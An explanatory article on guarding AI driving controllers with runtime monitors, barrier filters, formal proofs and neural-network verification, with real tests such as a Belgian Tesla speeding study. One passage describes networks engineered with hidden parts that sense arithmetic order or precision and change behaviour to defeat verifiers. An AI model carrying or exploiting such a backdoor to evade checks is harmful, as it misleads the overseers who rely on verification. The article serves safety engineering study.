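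The formula treats $b$ and the slope as known. In *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016), a simulated car with a barrier-based cruise control drove over hills that its controller could not measure. The greater the uncertainty about the slope, the further the car's gap to the car ahead could fall below the required distance.

| Design | What engineers have to supply | What replaces an unsafe command |
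|---|---|---|
| Simplex | A trusted fallback and a test of whether it would still work | The fallback |
| Shield | A model with a manageable number of situations and actions | An action from the allowed set |
| Barrier function | A formula for the remaining room and for how commands change it | The nearest safe command |

All three designs also need the car's speed, the next limit and the distance to it. For a speed limit, one inequality gives everything in the middle column, so the choice of design mostly affects comfort.

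### How often the filters step in

*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) compared switching filters with optimizing filters, which look for the nearest safe command, as barrier filters do. Each kind had two versions, one that used a safe set computed in advance and one that simulated the fallback. All four kept the simulated spacecraft safe, and the switching filters needed less computation.

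In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) tested a barrier filter on a full-size car. They asked a professional driver to try to leave a marked corridor on a closed course at speeds of up to 75 km/h. The filter changed the driver's commands 84 percent of the time, and near the edge it often steered the opposite way. The car's center of gravity stayed in the corridor in every session. The 84 percent is high because the driver was trying to get out, so it reflects the driver's behavior as much as the filter's. The test is good evidence about one car on dry pavement, but it is not a proof. A neural network had learned which states were safe, and Sahin and colleagues call the result uncertified.

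In simulation, they also gave the filter a wrong value for the grip of the tires, whose true friction coefficient was 0.92. With an error of 0.1, the car stayed in the corridor. With an error of 0.2, it left in 40 percent of runs when the filter assumed too little grip and in 43 percent when it assumed too much. On a more slippery surface, it left in 17 percent of runs when the filter assumed too little grip and in 73 percent when it assumed too much. Assuming too little grip still caused failures because the filter's corrections were then designed for a car with less grip than this one had. A speed limiter does not have this problem, because underestimating the brakes only makes the car slow down early.

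Several recent filters have reduced collisions by AI drivers in simulation. In *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), an undertrained driving program averaged between 7 and 29 collisions in each of four scenarios without the filter, and none with it. In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026), Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues attached a rule-based guard to a much better driver and reduced safety-critical collisions by up to 53 percent without lowering the overall driving score. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) reports that collisions fell from 8.2 to 5.6 per kilometer while the cars completed more of their routes. It also warns that a low collision count can be misleading, because a stalled car never reaches the dangerous part of the test.

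Collisions still occurred in the last two cases, and a filter can also interfere with the AI it protects. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025), a barrier filter kept pushing a robot arm into positions absent from its learned controller's training data. In tasks near a person, the arm completed 43 percent with this filter and 80 percent with one that kept it on its intended path. A speed limiter resembles the second filter if it only slows the car along the AI's chosen route. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) proposes another remedy, a filter that makes a small correction early if this will avoid larger ones later.

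### Why guard the AI instead of proving it safe?

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, make the general case for guarding AI with simpler, conventionally engineered components. They argue that a self-driving car may have to be about as reliable as an airliner, whose critical failures must be rarer than one in a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take around a billion hours of failure-free driving, or some 115,000 years. Airliners get certified because engineers also understand how their systems work. Nobody understands a large neural network in that way, but a small guard can be understood completely. Hobbs and colleagues add that the guard's verification remains valid when the manufacturer changes the AI, which is a big advantage for a car with regular software updates.

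Bloomfield and Rushby, unlike Tegmark and Omohundro, consider proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" speculative. They support guards because they do not expect anyone to prove much about the AI itself.

A guard checks the AI driver's commands against a description of the car's surroundings. If AI produced that description, the guard is no more reliable than the AI. For example, if the car's cameras miss a pedestrian, a guard that uses the same cameras and software will let the car drive on. A guard that keeps an unmanned aircraft inside a given block of airspace avoids this problem, because ordinary navigation equipment can determine the aircraft's position. A guard against collisions usually can't avoid it. Such a guard can use simple radar and brake hard for anything in the way, which leads to false alarms, or it can use AI to tell a cardboard box from a child, but nobody can yet assure that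 the AI will do this reliably. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) addresses this problem by pairing learned components with safety components in perception as well as in control.

A speed limiter falls between the aircraft and the collision guard in how much it depends on AI. It can measure the car's speed without AI and look up the limit on a map, but a temporary sign at roadworks may not be on any map, so something has to read the sign.

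### Too strict or too loose?

Critics of provable safety argue that, in all these designs, a gate between the AI and the car that passes only provably safe commands will block too many for the car to drive well. They say that if the gate passes enough commands for normal driving, nobody will be able to prove that all of them are safe.

Advocates accept that this is the hardest part of the approach and that some problems remain unsolved, but they see no reason to think it impossible. They say that right-of-way rules are simple once the car has recognized the situation, that a short formula gives the distance needed for a lane change, and that the gate otherwise mostly has to restrict speed, which is easy to check.

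*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) measures two errors in safety filters, which correspond to the two sides of the dilemma. In a "false safe", the filter treats a dangerous state as safe. In a "false unsafe", it treats a harmless state as dangerous, which reduces performance but not safety. The dilemma hardly affects the field's usual example, a speed limit on a road with a known slope, because the braking condition describes the safe states almost exactly and both errors can therefore be small.

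Over-restriction is more serious when other vehicles are involved. The filter in *Optimal control barrier functions for RL based safe powertrain control* (2024) keeps a car from hitting the one in front by replacing the AI's torque request with the nearest safe one. The harder the car in front might brake, the more harmless situations the filter rules out. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), a filter designed only to avoid collisions kept small simulated race cars safe in 98.2 percent of 1,000 races, but left them stuck behind slower opponents, with about one overtake per race. A filter that also accounted for the goal of getting ahead was safe in 98.0 percent of races and allowed nearly ten overtakes per race. This supports the advocates, because much of the over-restriction came from the first filter's design rather than from filtering itself. But the critics can point out that about one race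 in fifty was still unsafe, which falls short of a guarantee.

A device that restricts too much can also become a safety problem if people can switch it off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up by Auto GCAS would probably lead pilots to disable it. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground and pulled up when they became uncomfortable. The designers used the results to decide that the system should intervene only when less than 1.5 seconds remained, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted.

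### When stopping is not safe

The fallback for a speed limit is usually mild. The device brakes the car to the limit, then lets the AI carry on. Choosing a fallback is harder when the device can no longer do its job, perhaps because the speed sensor has died. A stationary car satisfies $\mathbf{G}\,(v \le L)$ even if it has stopped on a railway crossing with a train coming. The speed contract therefore can't be used to choose the fallback, which needs its own specification.

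Hobbs and colleagues require a fallback to end in a state where the machine can remain safely. A car or a helicopter-like drone can often come to rest, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, so its fallback may be to circle in clear airspace. A spacecraft can wait in a safe orbit. A car in the fast lane of a motorway or in a tunnel would need to reach a shoulder or an exit, which requires steering, a view of the surroundings and probably AI. It could brake hard without any of these, but *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that triggering emergency braking too often risks rear-end collisions. Cars can also do harm without hitting anything. Bloomfield and Rushby cite dozens of incidents, reported by San Francisco, in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders.

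Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several layers of protection, as in a nuclear power station, where a limitation system tries to keep the plant within safe bounds before the shutdown system has to act. In their example for a car, the main AI detects a cardboard box ahead and would drive over it. Close up, the last-resort guard would detect an unknown obstacle and slam on the brakes. A middle layer that also uses some AI could have changed lanes "just in case". The guarantee still comes from the crude last-resort guard, but the middle layer means it seldom has to act.

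Failure is easier to handle in Auto GCAS. If a subsystem it depends on fails, it does not activate, and the pilot flies without it. A speed limiter in a car with a human driver could do the same, though the limit would then go unenforced. In a driverless car, this would hand control back to the AI that the limiter is meant to restrain.

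## How is it proved that the enforcement works?

The braking condition in the last section was calculated for a single stretch of braking. Engineers still have to prove that a car whose device applies the condition in every control cycle never enters a slower zone too fast, however long the trip lasts and whatever the AI requests. Testing cannot prove this, because there are infinitely many combinations of speed, distance and request. A mathematical proof can cover them all, but it has to account for both the device's decisions, which happen at separate moments, and the car's continuous motion.

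### A program that includes the road

A hybrid program describes both. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give one for a car approaching a stop sign, which amounts to a speed limit of zero. With small changes, it describes a car approaching a zone that begins at position $m$ and has the limit $L$:

$$\Big(\,(a := -b \;\cup\; ?G;\; a := A);\;\; t := 0;\;\; \{x' = v,\; v' = a,\; t' = 1 \;\&\; v \ge 0 \wedge t \le \Delta\}\,\Big)^{*}$$

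The first part is the decision. The symbol $:=$ sets a value, $\cup$ means "either of these", and $?G$ means "go on only if $G$ is true". So the car may always brake at $b$, but it may accelerate at $A$ only if $G$ holds. The part in braces is the physics. The position $x$ changes at the rate $v$, the speed $v$ changes at the rate $a$, and the clock $t$ ensures that the next decision comes within $\Delta$ seconds. The star repeats everything any number of times. The program doesn't specify which permitted option the AI picks, so a proof about the program holds for every AI, whether or not anyone understands how that AI works.

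$G$ is the check from the last section, rearranged:

$$2b(m-x) + L^2 - v^2 \;\ge\; (A+b)(A\Delta^2 + 2v\Delta)$$

The left side is the car's remaining room, $h$, which also served as the barrier function. The claim to prove is a formula of differential dynamic logic, in which square brackets mean "after every possible run of this program":

$$h \ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; [\text{program}]\,(x \ge m \Rightarrow v \le L)$$

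A run may end at any instant, so the claim covers every moment of the drive and not only the ends of cycles.

The proof shows that $h \ge 0$ is an invariant. While the car moves, $h$ changes at the rate

$$\dot h = -2bv - 2va = -2v(a+b)$$

If the car brakes, $a$ equals $-b$ and the rate is zero, so the room stays exactly the same. If it accelerates, $h$ falls by $2(A+b)$ for every meter travelled. In one cycle the car travels at most $v\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}A\Delta^2$ meters, so $h$ falls by at most $(A+b)(A\Delta^2 + 2v\Delta)$, and $G$ allowed the acceleration only because that much room was there. Either way, $h$ is still at least zero after the cycle, and therefore after the next one, and so on forever. Once the car reaches the zone, $2b(m-x)$ is zero or negative, so $h \ge 0$ implies $v \le L$. (Inside the zone, this invariant would force the car to keep slowing down, so a complete model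 would switch there to the plain rule $v \le L$.)

When the car is travelling at 45 km/h and is 26.5 meters from the 30 km/h zone, $h$ is about 72 m²/s². Accelerating at 2.5 m/s² for half a second reduces it to zero.

The proof uses each assumption at a specific step. The car must start with $h \ge 0$. The motor must never exceed $A$ and the device must never take longer than $\Delta$, or the car could lose more room than $G$ allows for. The brakes must deliver at least $b$, or $h$ shrinks even while the car is braking. For example, on the 5 percent downhill slope from the last section, a car that starts braking from 50 km/h at the last permitted moment enters the zone at about 34 km/h.

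### Two cars and a neural network

Realistic models have more cases, and a computer checks the proof. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid programs, to a case study set for the ABZ 2025 conference, in which a neural network drives a car on a highway. The model has two cars in a single lane. The other car may brake or accelerate at any moment, up to full braking or full acceleration. The network's car reacts at least once every $T$ seconds, at intervals that may vary. Its braking strength may also vary but never falls below a guaranteed minimum. Neither car reverses or exceeds a top speed.

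The network's car may use any acceleration that passes a test. When it is behind, the test compares where the two cars would come to rest if the front one braked as hard as possible and the rear one braked only at its guaranteed minimum. If the chosen acceleration would leave the car moving after $T$ seconds, the test also requires that braking from the next cycle onward would be soon enough, which adds the same term that appears on the right of $G$. If the acceleration fails the test, a fallback brakes the car, or speeds it up if it is in front.

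Prebet and colleagues proved that the cars never collide if they start in a situation where the fallback would prevent a collision. The result holds for a trip of any length and for any values of the constants. For the car behind, the main proof took KeYmaera X about 15 seconds and 21,000 steps.

The proof so far covers any controller that passes the test. The network in the case study outputs three numbers, for braking, idling and accelerating, and the car takes the action with the highest number. The researchers added this selection step to the model and proved that the old model already allowed everything the new one can do, so the guarantee also holds for the new model.

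### Does the car still match the model?

A real car runs ordinary software, not a hybrid program. ModelPlex, a method that Prebet and colleagues used, partly addresses this by deriving a formula from the hybrid program. The formula compares the values before and after a decision and is true only if the program permits that step. For the speed limit, it would require the new acceleration to be $-b$, or to be $A$ with $G$ true. A device can evaluate the formula in every cycle without access to the AI's reasoning. The derivation comes with a proof, which matters because an engineer who rewrote the rule by hand might drop a term.

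ModelPlex can also derive a check on the physics, which tests whether the model's equations could lead from one measurement to the next. A car that has braked for half a second at 3 m/s² should be 5.4 km/h slower. On the downhill slope it is only about 4.5 km/h slower, which no run of the model can produce, so the check fails. By then, the car has already lost some of its room to stop. For this situation, Fulton and colleagues favor software that works out a corrected model and new, provably correct control rules while the machine is running. They call their first experiments with this exploratory. A speed limiter could more simply assume weaker brakes from then on and start braking earlier.

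VeriPhy extends the guarantee to the executable program. The code it generates runs the ModelPlex check on each of the controller's actions and substitutes the fallback if an action fails. Its proofs cover the translation into code and the machine's arithmetic. Another tool, Justified Speculative Control, uses this check as a shield. If the network's preferred action fails, the car takes the network's highest-ranked action that passes.

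### What verification found in the network

Prebet and colleagues first found that the networks supplied with the case study did not follow its written specification. The action "brake" only lowered a target speed by 5, so a car with a speed of 10 and a target of 20 would respond to "brake" by accelerating to 15. They therefore trained a new network whose actions matched the specification.

They then verified the network against the ModelPlex formula. A tool called NCubeV searched every situation in which the car could still avoid a collision, looking for those where the network's choice would violate the formula. It found thousands of regions of violations, and the researchers ran simulations from a point in each.

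| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe regions found | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Simulated crashes in ordinary traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Simulated crashes when the front car brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |
| Time needed | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |

Cars in the simulator seldom brake hard, so the first network had little chance to learn about it. In 1,000 runs with a hard-braking car in front, it crashed 99.6 percent of the time. With either of the two ModelPlex-based safeguards, it never crashed. (The researchers wrote their version of VeriPhy in Python, without its guarantees about the compiled code.)

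The second network was trained in simulations where cars started emergency braking with a probability of 15 percent per step. It had no crashes in 1,000 runs with a braking front car, but verification still found all the failures in the table, so the crash-free runs did not prove that it was safe. Its higher crash counts don't show that it drove worse than the first network, because the simulations behind them started from situations where it was known to fail.

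In 181 of the ordinary simulations and 40 of those with hard braking, the second car crashed even if it braked at once, which the proof rules out. The simulator caused these crashes because it calculates motion in small time steps. With finer steps they disappeared, but almost all the crashes caused by the network's choices remained. Neither network passed verification, so the guarantee applies only to a car with a safeguard. The physics check also had to be relaxed, because the simulator deviated from the model so often that the full check would have switched off Justified Speculative Control most of the time.

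### Verifying neural networks directly

A network that did pass verification could drive without a guard, which would be useful where there is no obvious fallback. Most verification tools take a network, a range of inputs and a property the output should have. They try to prove that every input in the range gives an output with that property, or to find an input that doesn't.

Many of these tools calculate upper and lower bounds on each neuron's output, layer by layer. Suppose an input $x$ lies between 0 and 1, two neurons each pass it on, and the network outputs the difference between them. The output is always 0, but bounding the two neurons separately only shows that it lies between −1 and 1. If the tool splits the range of $x$ in half and bounds each half separately, the bounds tighten to −0.5 and 0.5. The best tools keep track of how neurons depend on the input, which gives much tighter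 bounds, but they still have to split hard problems, sometimes an enormous number of times.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how thirteen tools did in July 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, which included networks for power systems, images and aircraft. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for it. Much smaller networks, with about 13,000 parameters, advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Some of the problems for these networks once took days, but three tools settled all 186 within about two minutes each.

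Network size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, because the range of inputs the proof has to cover also matters. Some of the properties for the largest network allow only a single pixel to change. In another set of problems, the tools had to prove that networks of up to 1.8 million parameters still recognize a road sign after slight changes to the pixels. No tool proved this in any of the 45 cases. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of them, and no tool settled the other nine. These networks use a simplified design that stores nearly all weights as +1 or −1, so little can be concluded from the result about the sign readers in current cars. Even a successful proof would only have shown that the answer stays the same near one particular photograph. Proving that the network reads speed limit signs correctly in general would require defining the set of all pictures of a "50" sign, which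 nobody can do.

For a controller with a few meaningful inputs, engineers can write down the right property. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, did so for a simulated car on a road 6 units wide with a crosswind. Using the proof assistant Agda, they proved that the car never leaves the road if the wind changes by at most 1 per time step, the position sensor is off by at most 0.25, and the controller $f$ satisfies

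$$|f(x,y) + 2x - y| < 1.25$$

for all current and previous sensor readings $x$ and $y$ between −3.25 and 3.25. A network verifier then proved that a small trained network has this property. The awkward part is that the network doesn't work in meters. Its inputs are rescaled positions between 0 and 1, so the same property looks different to each tool. The Vehicle software translates a single specification for all of them, and stores a fingerprint of the network so that the proof no longer counts if somebody retrains it. Daggitt and colleagues call the example a toy. Agda also has to take the verifier's result on trust.

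That trust is a weak point, because eight of the thirteen tools in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a counterexample. One unfinished tool did so 955 times, largely because of a late bug, and the winner did so once. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, made no such errors. The organizers eventually want tools to supply a proof whenever they report that a property holds, so that a much simpler program can check the proof.

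### Exact proofs and rounded numbers

Most of these proofs treat a network as a calculation with exact numbers, but computers round. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give a small example. In a common 64-bit number format, with rounding down,

$$(2^{53} + 1) - 2^{53} = 0 \quad\text{but}\quad (2^{53} - 2^{53}) + 1 = 1$$

The first sum loses the 1 because the format has too few digits to store it when added to so large a number. So the order of the additions affects the result, and on parallel hardware that order can change from one run to the next. The number format also affects the result. For example, $(2^{24}+1)-2^{24}$ is 1 in the 64-bit format and 0 in the 32-bit one.

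*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that rounding errors can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. Szász and colleagues later built networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but contain a hidden part that detects the order or precision of the calculation and changes the network's behavior in response. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. Verifying the network in exact arithmetic wouldn't help, because the car would still run it in rounded arithmetic.

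Less dramatic, unintentional errors also occur near a boundary. The competition had 50 problems about adaptive cruise control. α,β-CROWN reported a proof for 34 of them, and two other tools reported counterexamples for 17. These add up to 51, so at least one problem received both verdicts. The judges penalized nobody, presumably because the counterexample was valid only within the rules' rounding tolerance of 0.0001.

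Rounding error is much easier to handle in a speed limiter than in a neural network, because the limiter performs only a handful of operations. Engineers can bound the total error and add it to the safety margin, where it would be tiny compared with the speed sensor's error. They could also use whole numbers, such as the speed in millimeters per second. VeriPhy's verified arithmetic solves the same problem for more complicated guards.

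### Combining proofs with tests

Some parts of a car can't be proved to work correctly, such as a camera system that uses a neural network to estimate distances. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines proofs, simulated tests and explicit assumptions into one argument about the whole system. Each part has an assume-guarantee contract, and the tool calculates a lower bound on the probability that the overall contract holds.

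Their main example is an automatic emergency brake that should keep a minimum distance from the car in front. It measures the distance with radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The argument has several kinds of support:

- The manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's in clear weather. Vin and colleagues assume that these guarantees hold.
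- If two of three readings are accurate, so is the median, however wrong the camera may be. Lean confirmed the proof of this step.
- Lean also confirmed that the safety filter commands full braking whenever the measured distance is too short.
- The researchers assume that full braking slows the car as expected at least 99 percent of the time, a figure that a manufacturer could establish on a test track.
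- In the remaining conditions, such as snow, the only evidence comes from simulation.

The proofs and guarantees covered 35 percent of the simulated conditions, so all the testing could go into the other 65 percent. After eight hours, this combination of proofs and testing showed with 99.8 percent confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59 percent of cases. Testing the car as a whole for the same time gave 91.55 percent, which the combined method exceeded within 15 minutes. For a drone flying along a wall in wind, the combined method gave 99.81 percent and testing alone gave 99.61 percent. The researchers spent a long time writing the car's proofs by hand, while an AI model wrote the drone's proofs in minutes.

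The method makes good use of a testing budget, but 94.59 percent is far below the standard of one failure in a billion hours that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss. More testing would raise the result, but not to 99 percent. When two parts both have to work, ScenicProver adds their possible failure rates, and the assumption about the brakes alone keeps the result below that level. The figures also apply only to simulated driving, and Vin and colleagues leave the difference from real roads to future work.

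### What remains trusted

Even the best of these proofs rests on parts that it does not cover.

| Trusted part | What could be wrong | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The formula permits something the law forbids | A short formula that lawyers and engineers can both read |
| World model | The hill is steeper or the brakes weaker than assumed | Cautious values, and a running check such as ModelPlex's |
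| Proof checker | A bug lets a false proof through | A small checker, or a second one written independently |
| Compiler | The machine code differs from the program in the proof | Verified code generation, as in VeriPhy |
| Processor | A design flaw or a damaged memory cell changes a result | Two processors that compare their answers |
| Sensors | The measured speed or position is wrong | An error margin, and several sensors of different kinds |

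If the guarantee depends on a property of the neural network, the network verifier also belongs on the list, and the competition results suggest it would be one of the less reliable entries.

The checker and the compiler are the least worrying. Both are programs, so people can prove things about them too, and many other projects rely on them and would run into their bugs. Engineers can guard against a wrong slope or worn brakes only by measuring, allowing a margin and continuing to check.

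Fulton and colleagues point out that proofs of this kind normally take the positions of all relevant objects as given, exactly or to within a known error. In their stop sign example, the program contains the sign's position as the number $m$. A real car has to find out where a speed zone begins and what its limit is. If it mistakes a 30 zone for a 50 zone, it drives through at 50, even though the proof is still valid.

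## How does the car know which limit applies?

A speed limiter compares the car's speed with the limit. A margin easily covers a small error in the speed. The limit is harder to determine because it is a legal fact about a place, which no instrument can measure. The car has to get it from a camera that reads signs, from a map, or from a message from the road authority.

A camera can read a temporary sign on the day it goes up. But a truck, a branch or snow can hide the sign, and the camera may read a sign that applies only to an exit ramp or another lane. The camera must also read the sign early enough for the car to slow down before reaching it. A car that slows from 100 to 50 km/h at 3 m/s², with brakes that take half a second to respond, needs about 110 meters.

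A map works in fog and around bends, but it goes out of date when the authority changes a limit, and it seldom includes this week's roadworks. The car must also know which road it is on, and an error of a few meters can place it on the motorway instead of the service road alongside.

The road authority could also publish its limits as digitally signed data, which lets the car confirm who issued them and that nobody has altered them. The signature doesn't prove that the authority entered the right number, or that the roadworks crew told the authority about the new sign.

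Such a feed would be most useful for limits that change with the time of day, because a camera or a map may give the right limit without showing whether it is in force. American regulators are evaluating a complaint that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast in active school zones, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026).

### A 30 sign and a 50 on the screen

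In July 2026 johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, tested Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a system that does most of the driving while a human watches. The group drove one Model 3 for three days and about 400 km. Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* (2026) gives the main results. The car exceeded the limit on 16 of 29 road segments in Brussels with a 30 km/h limit, and in 5 of 12 residential zones with a limit of 20. On the 16 Brussels segments, its top speeds averaged 44 km/h. (The group's own summary, johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026), calls 44 simply the average speed.)

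Some of Tesla's speeding is by design. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page about the exemptions it requested from European rules, includes permission to exceed the detected limit to suit the surrounding traffic. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Full Self-Driving Europe* (2026) explains that drivers can also set an offset that allows up to 50 percent over the limit. The Belgian testers set the offset to zero and switched off a related setting called contextual maximum speed, so these settings do not explain what they found.

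The screen displayed a limit that was too high on roughly 90 percent of the segments. In some cases it briefly showed the 30 from the sign and then went back to 50, so the camera had read the sign and a later step discarded the result. The published accounts do not identify the cause. It could be an outdated map, or software that treats a sign for a whole zone as an ordinary sign that lapses at the next junction. If a limiter had used the displayed limit, its records would have shown no violation.

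The car displayed a limit above 30 on about 26 of the 29 segments (90%), but it was speeding on only 16. It kept to 30 on the other ten or so, presumably because of traffic or the shape of the road, which a contract can't rely on.

A test of one car with one software version on selected streets can't show how often the error occurs across Belgium, and the group that ran it has a cause to promote. But a mistake on nine segments out of ten is unlikely to be chance. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, had approved the system in April after tests that included more than 1,000 runs of its own, according to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. It told Reuters that it would consider the Belgian report as part of its monitoring. The Flemish transport ministry responded that the driver "remains 100% responsible", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System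 Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026). But the driver in the test was looking at a screen that showed 50. In September 2026 Tesla also released a study, which found that its cars do not speed excessively and that they match the traffic around them. Both findings can be true, because traffic in a 30 zone may well be travelling at 44.

### How accurate does the law require the reading to be?

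*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets an EU standard for intelligent speed assistance, a device that reads the limit from signs, maps or both, and warns the driver or limits the car's speed. In a test drive, the device must have the correct limit for at least 90 percent of the total distance, and for at least 80 percent of the distance on each kind of road (urban, non-urban, and motorways and similar roads). The drive covers 400 km on public roads, with at least a quarter on each kind and at least 15 percent in darkness. The testers may stop after 300 km if the score has stabilised.

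In a separate test, the testers put up at least three signs that are not in the car's map. The car must display each new limit within two seconds of passing the sign.

A device can pass after showing the wrong limit for 40 km out of 400. The score also treats limits that are too low and too high as equal errors, although only a limit that is too high makes a car speed. The figure applies to undamaged, unobstructed signs in reasonable weather. For limits that depend on the time of day or the weather, the device may assume the most common condition. A car that ignores a school-hours limit can therefore get full marks for that stretch of road.

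The timing is also too loose for a strict contract. Suppose a car passes a 30 km/h sign at 50 km/h. It may take two seconds to register the limit and, if it has a speed limiter, another 1.5 seconds to respond. Even if it then brakes at 3 m/s², the most the regulation allows, it will travel about 69 meters into the zone before slowing to 30 km/h.

This is deliberate, since the regulation describes the device as a "best-effort" aid and holds the driver responsible for the speed. The driver can override the limiter by pressing the accelerator harder, or switch the system off until the next start. The regulation also lets the system switch itself off while an automated system controls the speed and watches for hazards, so the law does not require it as a check on an AI driver.

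### When the sources disagree

Under the EU rule, a sign with a number takes precedence over any other information in the car. If the displayed limit is a guess, the device must show a question mark beside it. A speed limiter working without human input could also follow the sign, or apply the lowest limit from any source. The cases below are invented.

| Map | Camera | Possible explanation | Sign takes precedence | Lowest limit applies |
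|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | New roadworks | 30 | 30 |
| 30 | 50 | Outdated map, or a sign for another road | 50 | 30 |
| 120 | 30 | The camera read the sign for an exit ramp | 30 | 30 |
| 50 | No sign | No change, or a truck hid the sign | 50 | 50 |

The lowest limit is the natural choice for a contract that guarantees the car will never speed. If the map gives 30 and the camera reads 50, obeying the map delays the car and annoys a few drivers behind it. On a motorway, obeying the lower limit could be dangerous, because a car that brakes from 120 to 30 for no visible reason may get hit from behind. The limiter could instead cut the power and wait for the camera to read the sign again, but if the limit really is 30, the car is speeding while it waits.

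Two sources help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose the map and the camera each give too high a limit on 5 percent of roads. If the errors are unrelated, both are too high on only 0.25 percent of roads, and taking the lower figure corrects the rest. This calculation doesn't hold for a temporary sign hidden behind a parked truck. The map doesn't include the sign and the camera can't see it, so both give the limiter the same wrong limit.

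### Four trains without their speed restrictions

*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, describes a similar case in North Wales in October 2017, when four trains ran without their temporary speed restrictions. The line has no trackside signs for these restrictions. A computer at the control centre sends each train its permitted speed by radio, and equipment on the train enforces it. The seven restrictions were all on the approaches to level crossings, to give people time to see a train coming and get across.

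Shortly after 11 pm on 19 October, the computer restarted itself, as it did 10 to 12 times a year when it detected a conflict. The restart erased the temporary speed limits but not the permanent ones, which were stored in memory that survives a restart. A second system had to send the temporary limits again, but the part of its software that did this had failed, probably because of a corrupted database. RAIB could not confirm the cause because staff did not save the logs while restoring the service and the system overwrote them.

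To guard against this risk, the signallers had to compare the restrictions on their screen with a printed list before letting trains run again. But the software that had failed to send the restrictions was also supposed to update the screen, so the screen still showed the data from before the restart. Every restriction had a green flag, and the data matched the list. The button for resuming service should have been inactive, but it was active, and the signallers pressed it.

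There had been two clues. The first was an error message that appeared briefly on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally worked, and neither the signallers' training nor the manual mentioned such messages. The second was that the flags all came back at once. After a normal restart they return one at a time, as the computer confirms each restriction, but nobody was required to watch how they returned.

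The next morning, three trains crossed the line without any driver reporting a problem. The fourth went through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h, and its driver then reported a fault with his display. Nobody was hurt. To restore the service, a technician deleted the database, and staff typed the restrictions in again. A test train then ran slowly over the line while its driver confirmed that each restriction appeared in the cab. This was a much better check than looking at the signallers' screen, because it tested what the train had received.

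A French high-speed line with related equipment already had a simple remedy, which was to keep temporary restrictions in permanent memory. It did so because its track maintenance staff, who worked away from the signallers, would otherwise have had to check the restrictions after every restart. The supplier considered permanent memory unnecessary in Wales because the signallers checked the screen. RAIB made five recommendations, including better safety assurance for such software and a technical solution that did not depend on the signallers' check. Stewart (2024), in a letter from the rail regulator, recorded the last two as closed.

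The equipment on the trains enforced the speeds it received, but it could not distinguish a missing restriction from no restriction. A feed of road speed limits could avoid this by sending a complete list that has an expiry time and explicitly states "no restrictions" where there are none. If the list expires or has a gap, the car can detect that information is missing and slow down. Signing the messages would not be enough, because the car cannot check the signature on a message that never arrives.

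### Perception contracts

Sensors that rely on neural networks make errors too, but engineers can allow for the size of some of those errors. A perception contract states how large the error may be, and under what conditions. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* describes the method, which Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois developed. The researchers start with a controller that would be safe if it perceived its surroundings perfectly. They then work out a range of error for the perception system and prove that the vehicle stays safe while the error stays within it.

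In the article's example, a driver whose speedometer is never off by more than 5 mph avoids speeding by keeping the needle 5 mph below the limit. This 5 mph is the margin $\varepsilon$ from the speed rule. The method also applies a margin like this to quantities that a neural network infers from images, such as the car's distance from the center of its lane.

Mitra's group used it to prove the safety of lane tracking for cars and landing systems for aircraft. The aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the guarantees for landing a drone on an aircraft carrier. Boeing found in simulations that the method improved an airplane's alignment before landing, and planned to try it on an experimental aircraft.

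The proof assumes that the error stays in range. The evidence that a given network meets this assumption is statistical, and it depends on how well the data represent the fog, rain and glare the vehicle will meet. Dragos Margineantu of Boeing considers this uncertainty one of the biggest challenges, because most errors come from things people wrongly think they know.

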